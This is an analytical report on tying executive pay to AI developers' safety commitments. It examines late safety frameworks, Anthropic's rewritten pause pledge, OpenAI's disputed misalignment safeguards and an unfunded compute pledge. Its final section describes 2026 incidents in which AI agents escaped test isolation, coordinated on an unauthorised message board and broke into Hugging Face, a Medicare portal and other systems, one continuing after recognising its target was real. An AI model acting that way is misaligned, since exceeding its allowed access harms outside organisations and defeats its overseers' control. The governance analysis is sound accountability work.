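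A pay committee would do better to start with METR's approach, because people can disagree about whether a framework's thresholds are clear enough but not about whether the framework exists. The committee would still need to require some minimum content. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Without a minimum, a company could meet the deadline by publishing any document with "safety" in its title.

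IBM and Samsung might also say that the promise did not apply to them. The Seoul signatories undertook to develop their frontier models responsibly and to publish a framework showing how. The text covers only frontier models, so a company that builds none arguably has nothing to publish. That defence would be awkward for a company that had accepted the publicity of signing, but it could succeed under a clause that resolves doubts in the employee's favour. A drafter could rule it out by requiring any company without frontier models to confirm that in a one-page public statement by the same date.

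According to METR, four of the original signatories still had no framework by December 2025, and neither did two companies that had joined later, 01.AI and Minimax. Mistral was at least 294 days late by then. Because the commitments were voluntary, only a pay clause would have imposed a financial penalty for missing the deadline.

### xAI's draft and its second deadline

xAI posted an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit. The draft that xAI (2025) published did not really do what the company had promised at Seoul. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but all eleven thresholds in xAI's draft were placeholders. On a test of practical virology, for example, the limit was "X%", with 15% as an illustration. xAI also expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which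 left out everything it was already building.

xAI then wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months," which set a new deadline of 10 May. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project pointed out when that date passed without a new version. A second copy of the draft is dated 20 February, which would move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date too.

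xAI's lawyers could argue that a plan is not a promise. This would be a good defence if the sentence stood alone, but xAI had already undertaken at Seoul to publish a framework by February. The three months were extra time that it gave itself to finish an overdue document, and 10 May is the more generous of the two dates. They could also argue that xAI had promised only an "updated version", so it could have met its deadline by changing a few words of the draft. That is true, and it is a reason to specify the contents of a document as well as its date. But xAI did not publish even a lightly edited version by May.

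xAI's finished framework (xAI 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after 10 May and 191 days after the summit opened. Gallagher counts from the summit and calls it six months late. No finished framework existed on either date, so for the publication clause, the choice between them affects only the length of the delay.

### Whether the delays mattered

xAI's breach would be enough for a penalty even if the delay did no harm. A committee that wanted to set a fair amount would still ask what had gone wrong because of the delay, and the answer for xAI is unclear.

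The August text was better than the February draft. It lists steps in making biological and chemical weapons, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies, on which xAI's models should refuse detailed help. It also replaces the draft's eleven placeholders with two actual thresholds. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The draft had already given the same figure as its example for MASK.

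xAI also launched a major model during the delay. By mid-July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report, which Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its rival Anthropic, called "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). If the framework had been ready in May, xAI would have had to compare Grok 4 with the biology limit before the launch, or explain why not. This is the best argument that the delay was material. The reply is that the draft covered only models whose development had not begun by February, so xAI might have excluded Grok 4 anyway. A week after publishing the finished framework, the company released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and said that the threshold did not apply to it. That makes it harder to believe that an earlier framework would have stopped a launch.

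Google's delay was much shorter, but it came at a worse time. PauseAI describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as arguably the most capable model any company had released by then, and for 22 days the public had no information about its dangerous abilities. A reasonable director might have cared a good deal about the delay, depending on the reason for it. If Google had finished the tests and was only slow to write them up, the delay deprived outsiders of information but did not make the model less safe. If Google was still testing in April, it had released the model without knowing the results. Google said it had tested the model before release, but no document in the record confirms or refutes this.

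A company can settle that question in advance by saving a dated copy of its test results on the day of release and giving it to the directors. The public card could then follow within a fixed period. Some people who discussed the Gemini case preferred a deadline a month after release, because they feared that a same-day deadline would lead companies to rush their evaluations and pull safety staff away from more useful work. This seems right for the longer technical report, but a company that has finished its tests can publish a short card with the main results and known limitations on release day with little extra work.

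Late publication may also be a sign of wider neglect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh, down from fourth, and Mistral last. Both had missed the Paris deadline. But the index rewards transparency, so companies that publish little tend to score badly for that reason alone, and a low score can't show that a late framework made a company's models more dangerous.

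### A penalty that grows with the delay

Suppose the fixed share in the publication clause is 10% and the responsible executive has a share award worth $1 million. She loses $100,000 whether the document is a day late or a year late. After the first day, she has no further financial reason to hurry. A sliding penalty would give her one:

> If the company publishes a promised safety document late, it must cancel 0.1% of the responsible executive's share award for that year for each day of delay, up to 20%. If the company promised a report on a model but gave no date, the report is due on the first day members of the public can use the model.

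The second sentence supplies the date that Google never gave. The rates are only for illustration. The table applies them to a $1 million award and adds a case of late tests at Anthropic to check how the clause treats small delays.

| Case | Days late | Sliding penalty | Fixed 10% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, if the clause covered tests | 3 | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, counted from 25 March 2025 | 22 | $22,000 | $100,000 |
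| xAI's framework, counted from 10 May 2025 | 102 | $102,000 | $100,000 |
| Mistral's framework, still missing in December 2025 | At least 294 | $200,000 (the maximum) | $100,000 |

These amounts look more sensible than a flat $100,000, but the penalty for Gemini is probably too small to change anyone's behaviour. If the executive also owns $20 million of the company's shares, an early release that raises the share price by just over 0.1% would earn her more than the $22,000 she loses. She could reasonably accept the penalty, launch on time and write the card afterwards.

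The number of days late is also a poor measure of how much a delay matters. A model card is most useful in the first weeks, when people are deciding whether and how to use the model, and loses much of its value once a newer model replaces it, while a framework should guide a company's decisions for years. The daily rate could therefore be higher for cards. At 0.5% a day, the penalty for the Gemini delay would be $110,000, slightly more than for xAI's much longer delay.

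The maximum prevents a forgotten document from eventually costing an executive her whole award, but it also means the penalty stops growing after 200 days. By December 2025, an executive at Mistral would have had nothing more to lose by waiting. A company could instead freeze an executive's vesting from the deadline until it publishes the document, then release the shares. If 100 of her shares vest each month, a 22-day delay would hold up one instalment at most, and xAI's delay would have held up three or four. A freeze is a mild penalty for a short delay, but it holds up more shares until the company publishes, so it works even for a company that seems willing never to do so. It would probably be best to combine a daily reduction for the first months with a freeze that lasts until publication.

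A daily penalty of any size would give an executive a strong incentive to publish something, but it wouldn't ensure that the document had any substance. xAI's draft shows how little a company might think sufficient. The clause should therefore list the minimum contents. For a card, the four items in the White House commitment would be enough. For a framework, the clause could require at least one numerical or otherwise checkable threshold for each severe risk it covers, and a statement of what the company will do if a model crosses it. xAI's February draft would have failed that test because its thresholds were placeholders.

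Judging quality beyond that minimum is a job for outside experts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These criteria could help a board improve its framework, but a pay committee that had to score all 65 before it could act on a late document would lose the main advantage of a deadline.

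### Anthropic's three days

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It reported completing one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic says in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it used the three days to improve the evaluations and that the lapse posed minimal risk to the safety of its models.

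The publication clause would not apply, because it covers promised documents and the late item was a set of tests. But a drafter who reads about rushed testing at OpenAI might want to extend the clause to late tests. In this case, a fixed penalty would then take $100,000 from someone because a team had spent three more days doing its work better. Under the sliding penalty she would lose $3,000, which might be less than the cost of the committee's meeting.

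Even the small penalty could discourage a company from reporting such a lapse. Anthropic found this one itself and disclosed it publicly, though no outsider seems to have known about it. It also concluded from its review that its policy needed "more flexibility". That may have been sensible for the tests in question, but a company that wanted fewer deadlines would say the same thing.

The directors' waiver from the minimum test window would work here too. The team would have to explain in advance why three more days would improve the tests, and nobody would lose pay if the directors agreed. The company could also halve the penalty for any delay that it discloses before an outsider finds it. This would reduce the incentive to hide a late test but not remove it.

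### Whose pay the clause would reduce

In most of these cases, the public does not know which executive was responsible for the document. Anthropic is the exception because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, held that post during the year under review, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. A clause that covered late tests would therefore have been easiest to apply at Anthropic, which had the shortest delay and was the most open about it.

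xAI wrote in February 2025 that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The August framework also mentions risk owners but names none, and neither text makes anyone responsible for publishing the framework itself. Under the clause as drafted, xAI could say that no executive was responsible for the document. The remedy is a default rule that the chief executive is responsible unless the company named someone else before the deadline. In xAI's case, that would be Musk.

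| Case | Does the publication clause apply? | Whose pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | No, but yes if undated reports are due on the day of public access | The Google DeepMind executive responsible for model cards |
| Deep research card | The same as for Gemini | The OpenAI executive responsible for system cards |
| GPT-4.1, no report | Probably not, because the promises covered only frontier models | Nobody's |
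| Llama 4 card | No, a short card is not a late one | Nobody's |
| xAI's framework | Yes | The chief executive, under the default rule |
| Frameworks missing at Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu | Yes, unless the company had no frontier models | The chief executive, under the default rule |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No, because they were not a document | The Responsible Scaling Officer, if the clause covered tests |

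At Google, as at Larkfield, the person responsible for the card could lose pay under the clause while whoever caused the delay loses nothing. The head of product said the card was missing because the model was labelled experimental, but someone more senior may have made the decision. A drafter could make the executive who approves a public release jointly responsible for the card, so that they share the penalty if the model launches before the card is ready.

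## Promises that were rewritten, disputed or not funded

A pay committee can tell whether a document is late if the deadline hasn't changed, but for the following promises it would first have to decide which version counted and what it meant. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The same month, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's framework required, and OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team without settling how to measure it.

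### Anthropic's pause pledge before and after the rewrite

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. The levels are numbered sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education make biological or chemical weapons.

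Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, was more specific. If a model needed Level 3 security that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could use equally protective interim measures. It would not train another model of similar or greater ability in the meantime. If a model already in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" until the security was in place.

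Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

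Anthropic has not promised to stop if it is in a close race with careless competitors. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to its own version history. Because pausing is optional, there is no commitment for a pay clause to enforce.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told Time it made no sense to make unilateral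 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything. They have a point, because a promise to stop matters most in a close race, when it is also hardest to keep. Anthropic's defenders could reply that the pledge was never unconditional. A footnote in the 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but to use that exception it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0 it can continue without invoking an exception, though it must still explain its reasoning in a public report.

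The evidence for this episode is unusually good because Anthropic published both texts, and changing the central promise of a safety policy is clearly material. But the episode falls outside the wording of the clauses. Anthropic had always said it could amend the policy, and removing a promise is different from breaking it. To apply them, a committee would need to find that Anthropic had trained or released a model without safeguards the policy required at the time.

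### A security duty narrowed eight days before it applied

An earlier change comes closer to what a pay clause should prevent. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft. Eight days later, according to *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the company announced its first Level 3 protections. They came with Claude Opus 4, whose release Anthropic describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

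Before the change, Anthropic had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, a group it defined as any employee who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access, so an employee could count as sophisticated without being skilled at theft. Anthropic did not define those systems in the policy or say how many of its staff could use them.

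Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that the few employees able to steal it added little risk. This reasoning is plausible for weapons, but it does not explain the timing of the revision. Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic did record the change in the policy's public changelog, though few people would have noticed it there.

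It is not public whether Anthropic's security would have met the older standard on 22 May. If it would have, the revision made no difference to anyone's pay. If not, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, may have removed a requirement just before they would have broken it. Under the policy, the two executives propose changes for the board to approve. The two also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, so a pay clause would cover them first.

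Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may also have abandoned a 2023 promise about Level 4 before the same launch. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025 because, it said, dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. By May it had published thresholds for Level 4 but left the safeguards to a future update.

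### Which version should count

A pay clause tied to Anthropic's policy "as amended" would still work against someone who broke the current version. Version 3.0 contains some precise procedural rules. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The publication clause could apply to a late report, and the approval clause could apply to a model released without a required approval.

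A pay clause tied to a safety policy as amended could never penalise anyone for weakening that policy. The people with the most pay at risk could propose a weaker rule, get the board's approval and then do what the old rule had prohibited. The directors on the pay committee would usually have voted for the change.

The alternative is to tie each share award to the version of the text in force when the company made the award. An executive who received shares in November 2024 would then have to comply with the November 2024 text until all of those shares had vested. Nobody could weaken the conditions on her shares, and she would know from the start what they were.

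Tying each share award to a frozen version of the policy also causes problems. Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by 26 May 2026, four of them since that February. An executive who receives shares every year could hold awards under four versions, and the same decision might make her forfeit some shares but not others. She could also lose pay because the company improved its rules. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six because three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. An executive whose award was tied to the 2023 text could lose shares for following the new schedule.

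Freezing a promise's text also preserves its gaps. The 2025 text did not specify Level 4 safeguards. It required Anthropic to describe them before training or deploying a model that needed them, so a committee could check whether a description existed but not whether the safeguards were strict enough. The text also included the exception for reckless competitors and the power to amend the policy. Unless the clause excluded that power, the executive could argue that she had complied with the frozen text by amending it properly.

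A notice period would avoid most of these problems:

> If the company weakens a published safety promise, the original promise still applies to existing share awards for 12 months. Directors with no management job may shorten this period, but only if they do so before the change takes effect and publish their reasons. New promises apply to all share awards immediately.

The table compares the three approaches for someone who received her shares before the change in question. Only the first event has happened as described. The others are invented to test the wording.

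| Event | Policy as amended | Text frozen at award | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 eight days after narrowing the security standard | No penalty | Penalty if security fell short of the older standard | The same as frozen text |
| Anthropic trains a model in late 2026 that the old pause pledge would have stopped | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Anthropic waits five months between full tests in early 2025 | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty if directors had shortened the notice |
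| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report late in 2026 | Penalty | No penalty, because the older text did not require the report | Penalty |

Someone would still have to decide whether a change weakened the policy. Anthropic and Greenblatt disagreed about this in 2025, and both had reasonable arguments. The directors could treat any change as a weakening if it permitted something the previous text prohibited. This test would cover some trivial edits, but the directors could waive the notice for those in a few minutes.

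The notice period also leaves a company free to change its mind. Anthropic's board could have approved version 3.0 in February 2026, given the same reasons, and waived the notice period. But directors without management jobs would have had to decide specifically to remove a condition on their executives' pay, and to defend that decision in public.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman describing it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule this out and would apply the safeguards as a precaution.

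The dispute is over which safeguards the framework required. OpenAI had protections against misuse, such as monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse harmful requests, and its Safety Advisory Group found them sufficient. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required protections against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

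OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

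The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives OpenAI some support. It lists misalignment safeguards among the responses to a High cyber rating, but only for large-scale use inside the company, and it qualifies this with "probably", which suggests the rule was unclear. The standard for the safeguards is also loose. They should "sufficiently minimize the risk" from a model that escapes human control, and the commentary criticizes this wording for telling a developer almost nothing.

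Even on OpenAI's reading, the finding about autonomy is open to question. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It wrote in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model completed 80% of those simulations, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a separate test by Irregular, a security company.

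OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out a high level of cyber ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It could not measure autonomy definitively either, but assumed that the model fell short. The evidence on autonomy may have been stronger, but a committee should ask why OpenAI made the cautious assumption in only one of the two cases.

The missing safeguards would probably have been material to a reasonable director if the framework required them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do harm. But Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, and it found that the model rarely deceived people unprompted.

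None of the bright-line clauses would apply. The Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the model, nobody has alleged that the release lacked the chief executive's authority, and OpenAI published the system card on launch day. The misstatement clause also fits poorly because OpenAI disclosed its reading of the rule with the release, so even a reader who disagreed with that reading was not misled about it.

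That leaves only the risk-management clause to cover a release without the safeguards that a framework requires, which may be the most direct kind of broken promise. A drafter could extend the approval clause to cover missing safeguards, but the pay committee would then have to settle arguments like this one.

Settling who interprets an unclear rule, and when, would help. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer resolved any unintended ambiguity, so the people with the most pay at risk could decide what the rule meant. OpenAI explained its interpretation only in a document released with the model. The problem seems likely to recur. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Calvin argued that another OpenAI model appeared to have met the framework's higher "Critical" threshold.

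A company could require directors to approve in writing, before the release, any interpretation that removes a safeguard. Without that approval, the committee would apply the stricter reading to the executives who wrote or interpreted the rule, because executives who benefit from every ambiguity have a reason to write vague rules. Other employees would keep the benefit of the doubt, since an engineer who followed a manager's reading of an ambiguous rule did nothing unfair.

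The committee could therefore consider a pay penalty under the risk-management clause for the chief executive or his delegate, who approved the launch, and for whoever decided how to read the disputed rule. Members of the Safety Advisory Group would risk a penalty only if they had confirmed a finding they knew the tests could not support.

### An official finding under California's SB 53

The Midas Project's complaint had legal weight because SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks. Nolan describes such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the violation's severity and duration.

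SB 53 largely lets companies decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summarised the duty as adopting a plan of one's choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". This is a duty to follow the policy as amended, so Anthropic could drop its pause pledge without breaching it, while OpenAI would have breached it if the Midas Project's reading was right.

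GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53. But the law may enforce a different document from the one the public knows best. Anthropic addresses SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy does not use any law's definition of catastrophic risk. A pay clause that referred only to "the framework required by SB 53" could therefore miss the better-known promises, so the clause should list each document by name.

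An official finding would give a pay committee solid evidence from a source independent of the executives, and the committee would not have to decide what an ambiguous rule meant. A related pay cut could worry the executive who approved the release, even if a fine of a few million dollars did not worry a company of OpenAI's size.

A finding may never come, though. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state has limited staff, and it may prefer a settlement in which the company pays without admitting anything. Even a clear finding would concern the company and might not identify the person who made the decision. A clause could deal with these problems as follows:

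> When the company learns of an official investigation into whether it followed its safety framework, it must freeze vesting for the people who approved the release. If a court finds a violation, or the company pays to settle the claim, the pay committee must consider reducing those people's pay and publish its decision. The committee may also act without an official finding.

The committee is required only to "consider" a penalty because an automatic one would give executives a personal reason to spend the company's money fighting a sensible settlement. The last sentence prevents executives from treating the attorney general's silence as an acquittal.

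Under such a clause, the Midas Project's allegation alone would not have frozen anyone's vesting at OpenAI. It would still have justified an internal review, because it was public, specific and based on published documents. If California was investigating, OpenAI may have known about it even though the public did not.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. According to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the company gave the team four years and said it would dedicate 20% of its computing power to the work. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders resigned.

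About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. They said its leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for specialised chips, although the team never came close to using the pledged 20%. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Even a gap as large as the one between 20% and 2% can be disputed, because it depends on what OpenAI had promised. Quartz reported that, according to one person, the company never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The percentage could also have applied either to the computing power that OpenAI had already secured in July 2023 or to everything it acquired later. Developers were buying chips quickly, so those two amounts could soon have been very different.

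Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023 and was using 300 units a year while the team existed. If the team received 2% of those 300 units, it had 6 units a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due in the first year | Units received | Did OpenAI keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 6 | No |
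| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 20% of everything OpenAI used that year | 60 | 6 | No |
| 20 units in total, at any time in four years | 0 | 6 | Too early to tell |

The unit also matters, because counting chips gives an old chip the same weight as a new one. If the team's old chips did a third as much work as the company's average chip, its 6 units would be worth only 2, and OpenAI would have missed even the 5% target.

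On the last reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to catch up. Disbanding the team in May 2024 made it hard to believe that it would, though the company could say it had promised the computing power to the research, not to a particular team. A committee would then have to decide which other projects counted. If training a chatbot to be polite counted as alignment research, OpenAI could reach 20% without funding any work on superintelligence.

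The public evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources, so it would justify only an investigation and a freeze on vesting. But a company that rations chips has to track who uses them, so OpenAI's allocation records could show what the team requested, what it received and who denied the rest.

Underfunding the team was probably material. OpenAI had chosen the 20% figure itself, and a reasonable director would want to know that the team responsible for the company's most serious long-term risk was receiving only a tenth of that amount. The team's requests for computing power were reportedly refused, which weakens the best counterargument, that a new team could not have used so much in its first year.

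The risk-management clause is again the only one that clearly fits. A promise does not become a misstatement because the company later fails to keep it. The misstatement clause would apply if someone had told the directors or the public that the pledge was on track when it was not, but these reports do not describe such a statement.

The risk-management clause could cover the executive who allocated the chips, and the chief executive if he set the priorities or settled disputes between teams. Reports attribute the refusals only to OpenAI's "leadership", so the committee would need the records to identify anyone. The two heads of the Superalignment team should keep their pay. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was also OpenAI's chief scientist. A clause based purely on seniority might include him, even though his team had been asking for more chips.

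A drafter could make a funding promise easier to enforce by attaching a clause to it from the start:

> When the company promises computing power to a safety team, it must state the yearly amount in units of work and name the executive responsible. Each quarter, the executive and the head of the team must both report to the directors what the team requested and received. If the executive refuses requests within the promised amount, the company must reduce that executive's share award for the year by 10% times the fraction of the promised amount that was refused.

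If the company promised 20 units and the team requested 15 but received 6, the executive refused 9 units, or 45% of the promise. She would lose 4.5% of her award, or $45,000 if the award were $1 million. The clause counts requests so that the team has no reason to waste computing power to reach a target. The head of the team reports separately because an executive could otherwise discourage requests and then report that there had been none.

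Anthropic's current policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, so a committee would know whose pay to consider. But the policy gives no figure, so the officer could defend almost any budget as sufficient.

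## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and how they were disclosed

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, often over many steps. Neither company is known to have made a clear public promise to keep agents contained during testing, so most of the model clauses have little to enforce. The incident clause applies even if no promise was broken. It would have cut the pay of every executive officer at both companies, and the percentage cut would have been the same whether the company told its victims within days or after a month.

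### Three sets of break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the protections it gives to customers and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and looked for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

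METR sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's summary of their findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

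Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, as it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data, and another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped.

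The third episode happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when it entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent did see internal file names and aggregate statistics that were not public.

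### What counts as one incident

The incident clause lists a model's unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer system, and both companies admitted the facts. A pay committee could therefore have imposed a penalty without finding out who was at fault, but it would have had more trouble deciding how many to impose.

If the fixed share were 5% of an officer's award for each event, Anthropic's officers could lose 5%, 15% or 30%, depending on whether the events counted are the one underlying misunderstanding about internet access, the three victims or the six test runs. At OpenAI the range is much wider. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Twenty incidents would use up an entire award, though some of the 80 may not have been break-ins.

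A drafter could treat incidents with the same cause as one event, but OpenAI would then have reason to argue that nearly all of them had the same cause. At both Hugging Face and Medicare, for example, an agent without the usual safeguards was looking for answers to a test. An annual maximum would be simpler.

The clause also doesn't account for severity. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare hack minor, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents gained a system administrator's powers. It would be fairer for the clause to take a smaller share of pay when a break-in exposed no personal data and gave no lasting control. A committee could usually apply that test from the technical records.

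The word "entry" also needs a definition. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anyone may visit those websites, so an unexpected visit might be only a nuisance. The clause should cover an agent only if it reached something the owner had not opened to the public.

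### Whether either company broke a promise

The White House and Seoul commitments do not specify how to isolate a model during a test. The closest rule in OpenAI's framework is the one on misalignment safeguards that was disputed in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. That rule may apply only to large-scale use inside the company, and OpenAI could reasonably say that testing a model does not count as using it. Anthropic does not connect its three incidents to any commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

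The companies had apparently made no firm promise to report a break-in either. In October both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The publication clause does not apply to OpenAI's late notice to Australia, because OpenAI had not promised to give notice by any date.

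OpenAI had an internal rule, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the text is not public. After the attack, the company said it was adding clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting one, so the old plan was probably vague on both points. The approval clause would not apply in any case, because it covers deployment and these agents were in a test that OpenAI never meant for public use. To cover dangerous tests, a drafter could extend the clause to any run that requires sign-off under the company's rules.

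### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the cyber tests. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that they advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later an internal system failed because the agents had overloaded it. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

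The pay committee would have to decide whether this was a material failure of risk management. OpenAI made an admission relevant to that decision in its blog post of 26 August, where it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". This concedes that OpenAI fell short of a standard. In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that the signals "could have" done so, which means only that an earlier response was possible.

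OpenAI has a decent defence. It had tested the isolation beforehand, the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, and it repaired the damage it had found before it restarted. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "unprecedented". Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He may be right that it was foreseeable by July, because agents had already escaped the same restrictions in May and June.

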